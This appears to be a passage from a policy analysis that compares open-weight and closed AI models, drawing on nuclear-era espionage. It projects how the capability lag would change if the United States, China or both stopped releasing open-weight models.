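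If open models lagged closed ones by a year, chip controls would look much more successful. At the present rate of progress, closed models could do tasks about ten times as long as open ones could. Each unpublished model would also be more valuable to a thief, so the security of the leading companies' computers would matter more than their release policies. In the nuclear case, spies gave the Soviet Union much of the American bomb design while the United States was far ahead.

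The effect of stopping new open-weight releases would depend on which country did it. A US ban would not change the measured lag between open and closed models, because the best open model is Chinese. If China stopped new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but its lag would grow by a day each day. If American open developers stayed as far behind the frontier as Ergo is, they would match Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. From then on, the lag would be about 177 days instead of 93, and closed models would handle tasks 3.1 times as long as open models could, up from 1.8 times.

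China could restrict its open models without abandoning its stated policy. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a July speech, and in his next point called for risk awareness, security and control. R Street argues that if China did restrict its models, American open models would become more important, since they could become the only ones that neither government restricted.

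If both states closed their models, the nuclear comparison would fit better than it does now, because together they have about 90 percent of the supercomputer performance in Gomes's figures. Every model already published would still circulate, but would improve only through fine-tuning by its users. At the present rate, closed models would be able to do tasks ten times as long as they can today within a year.
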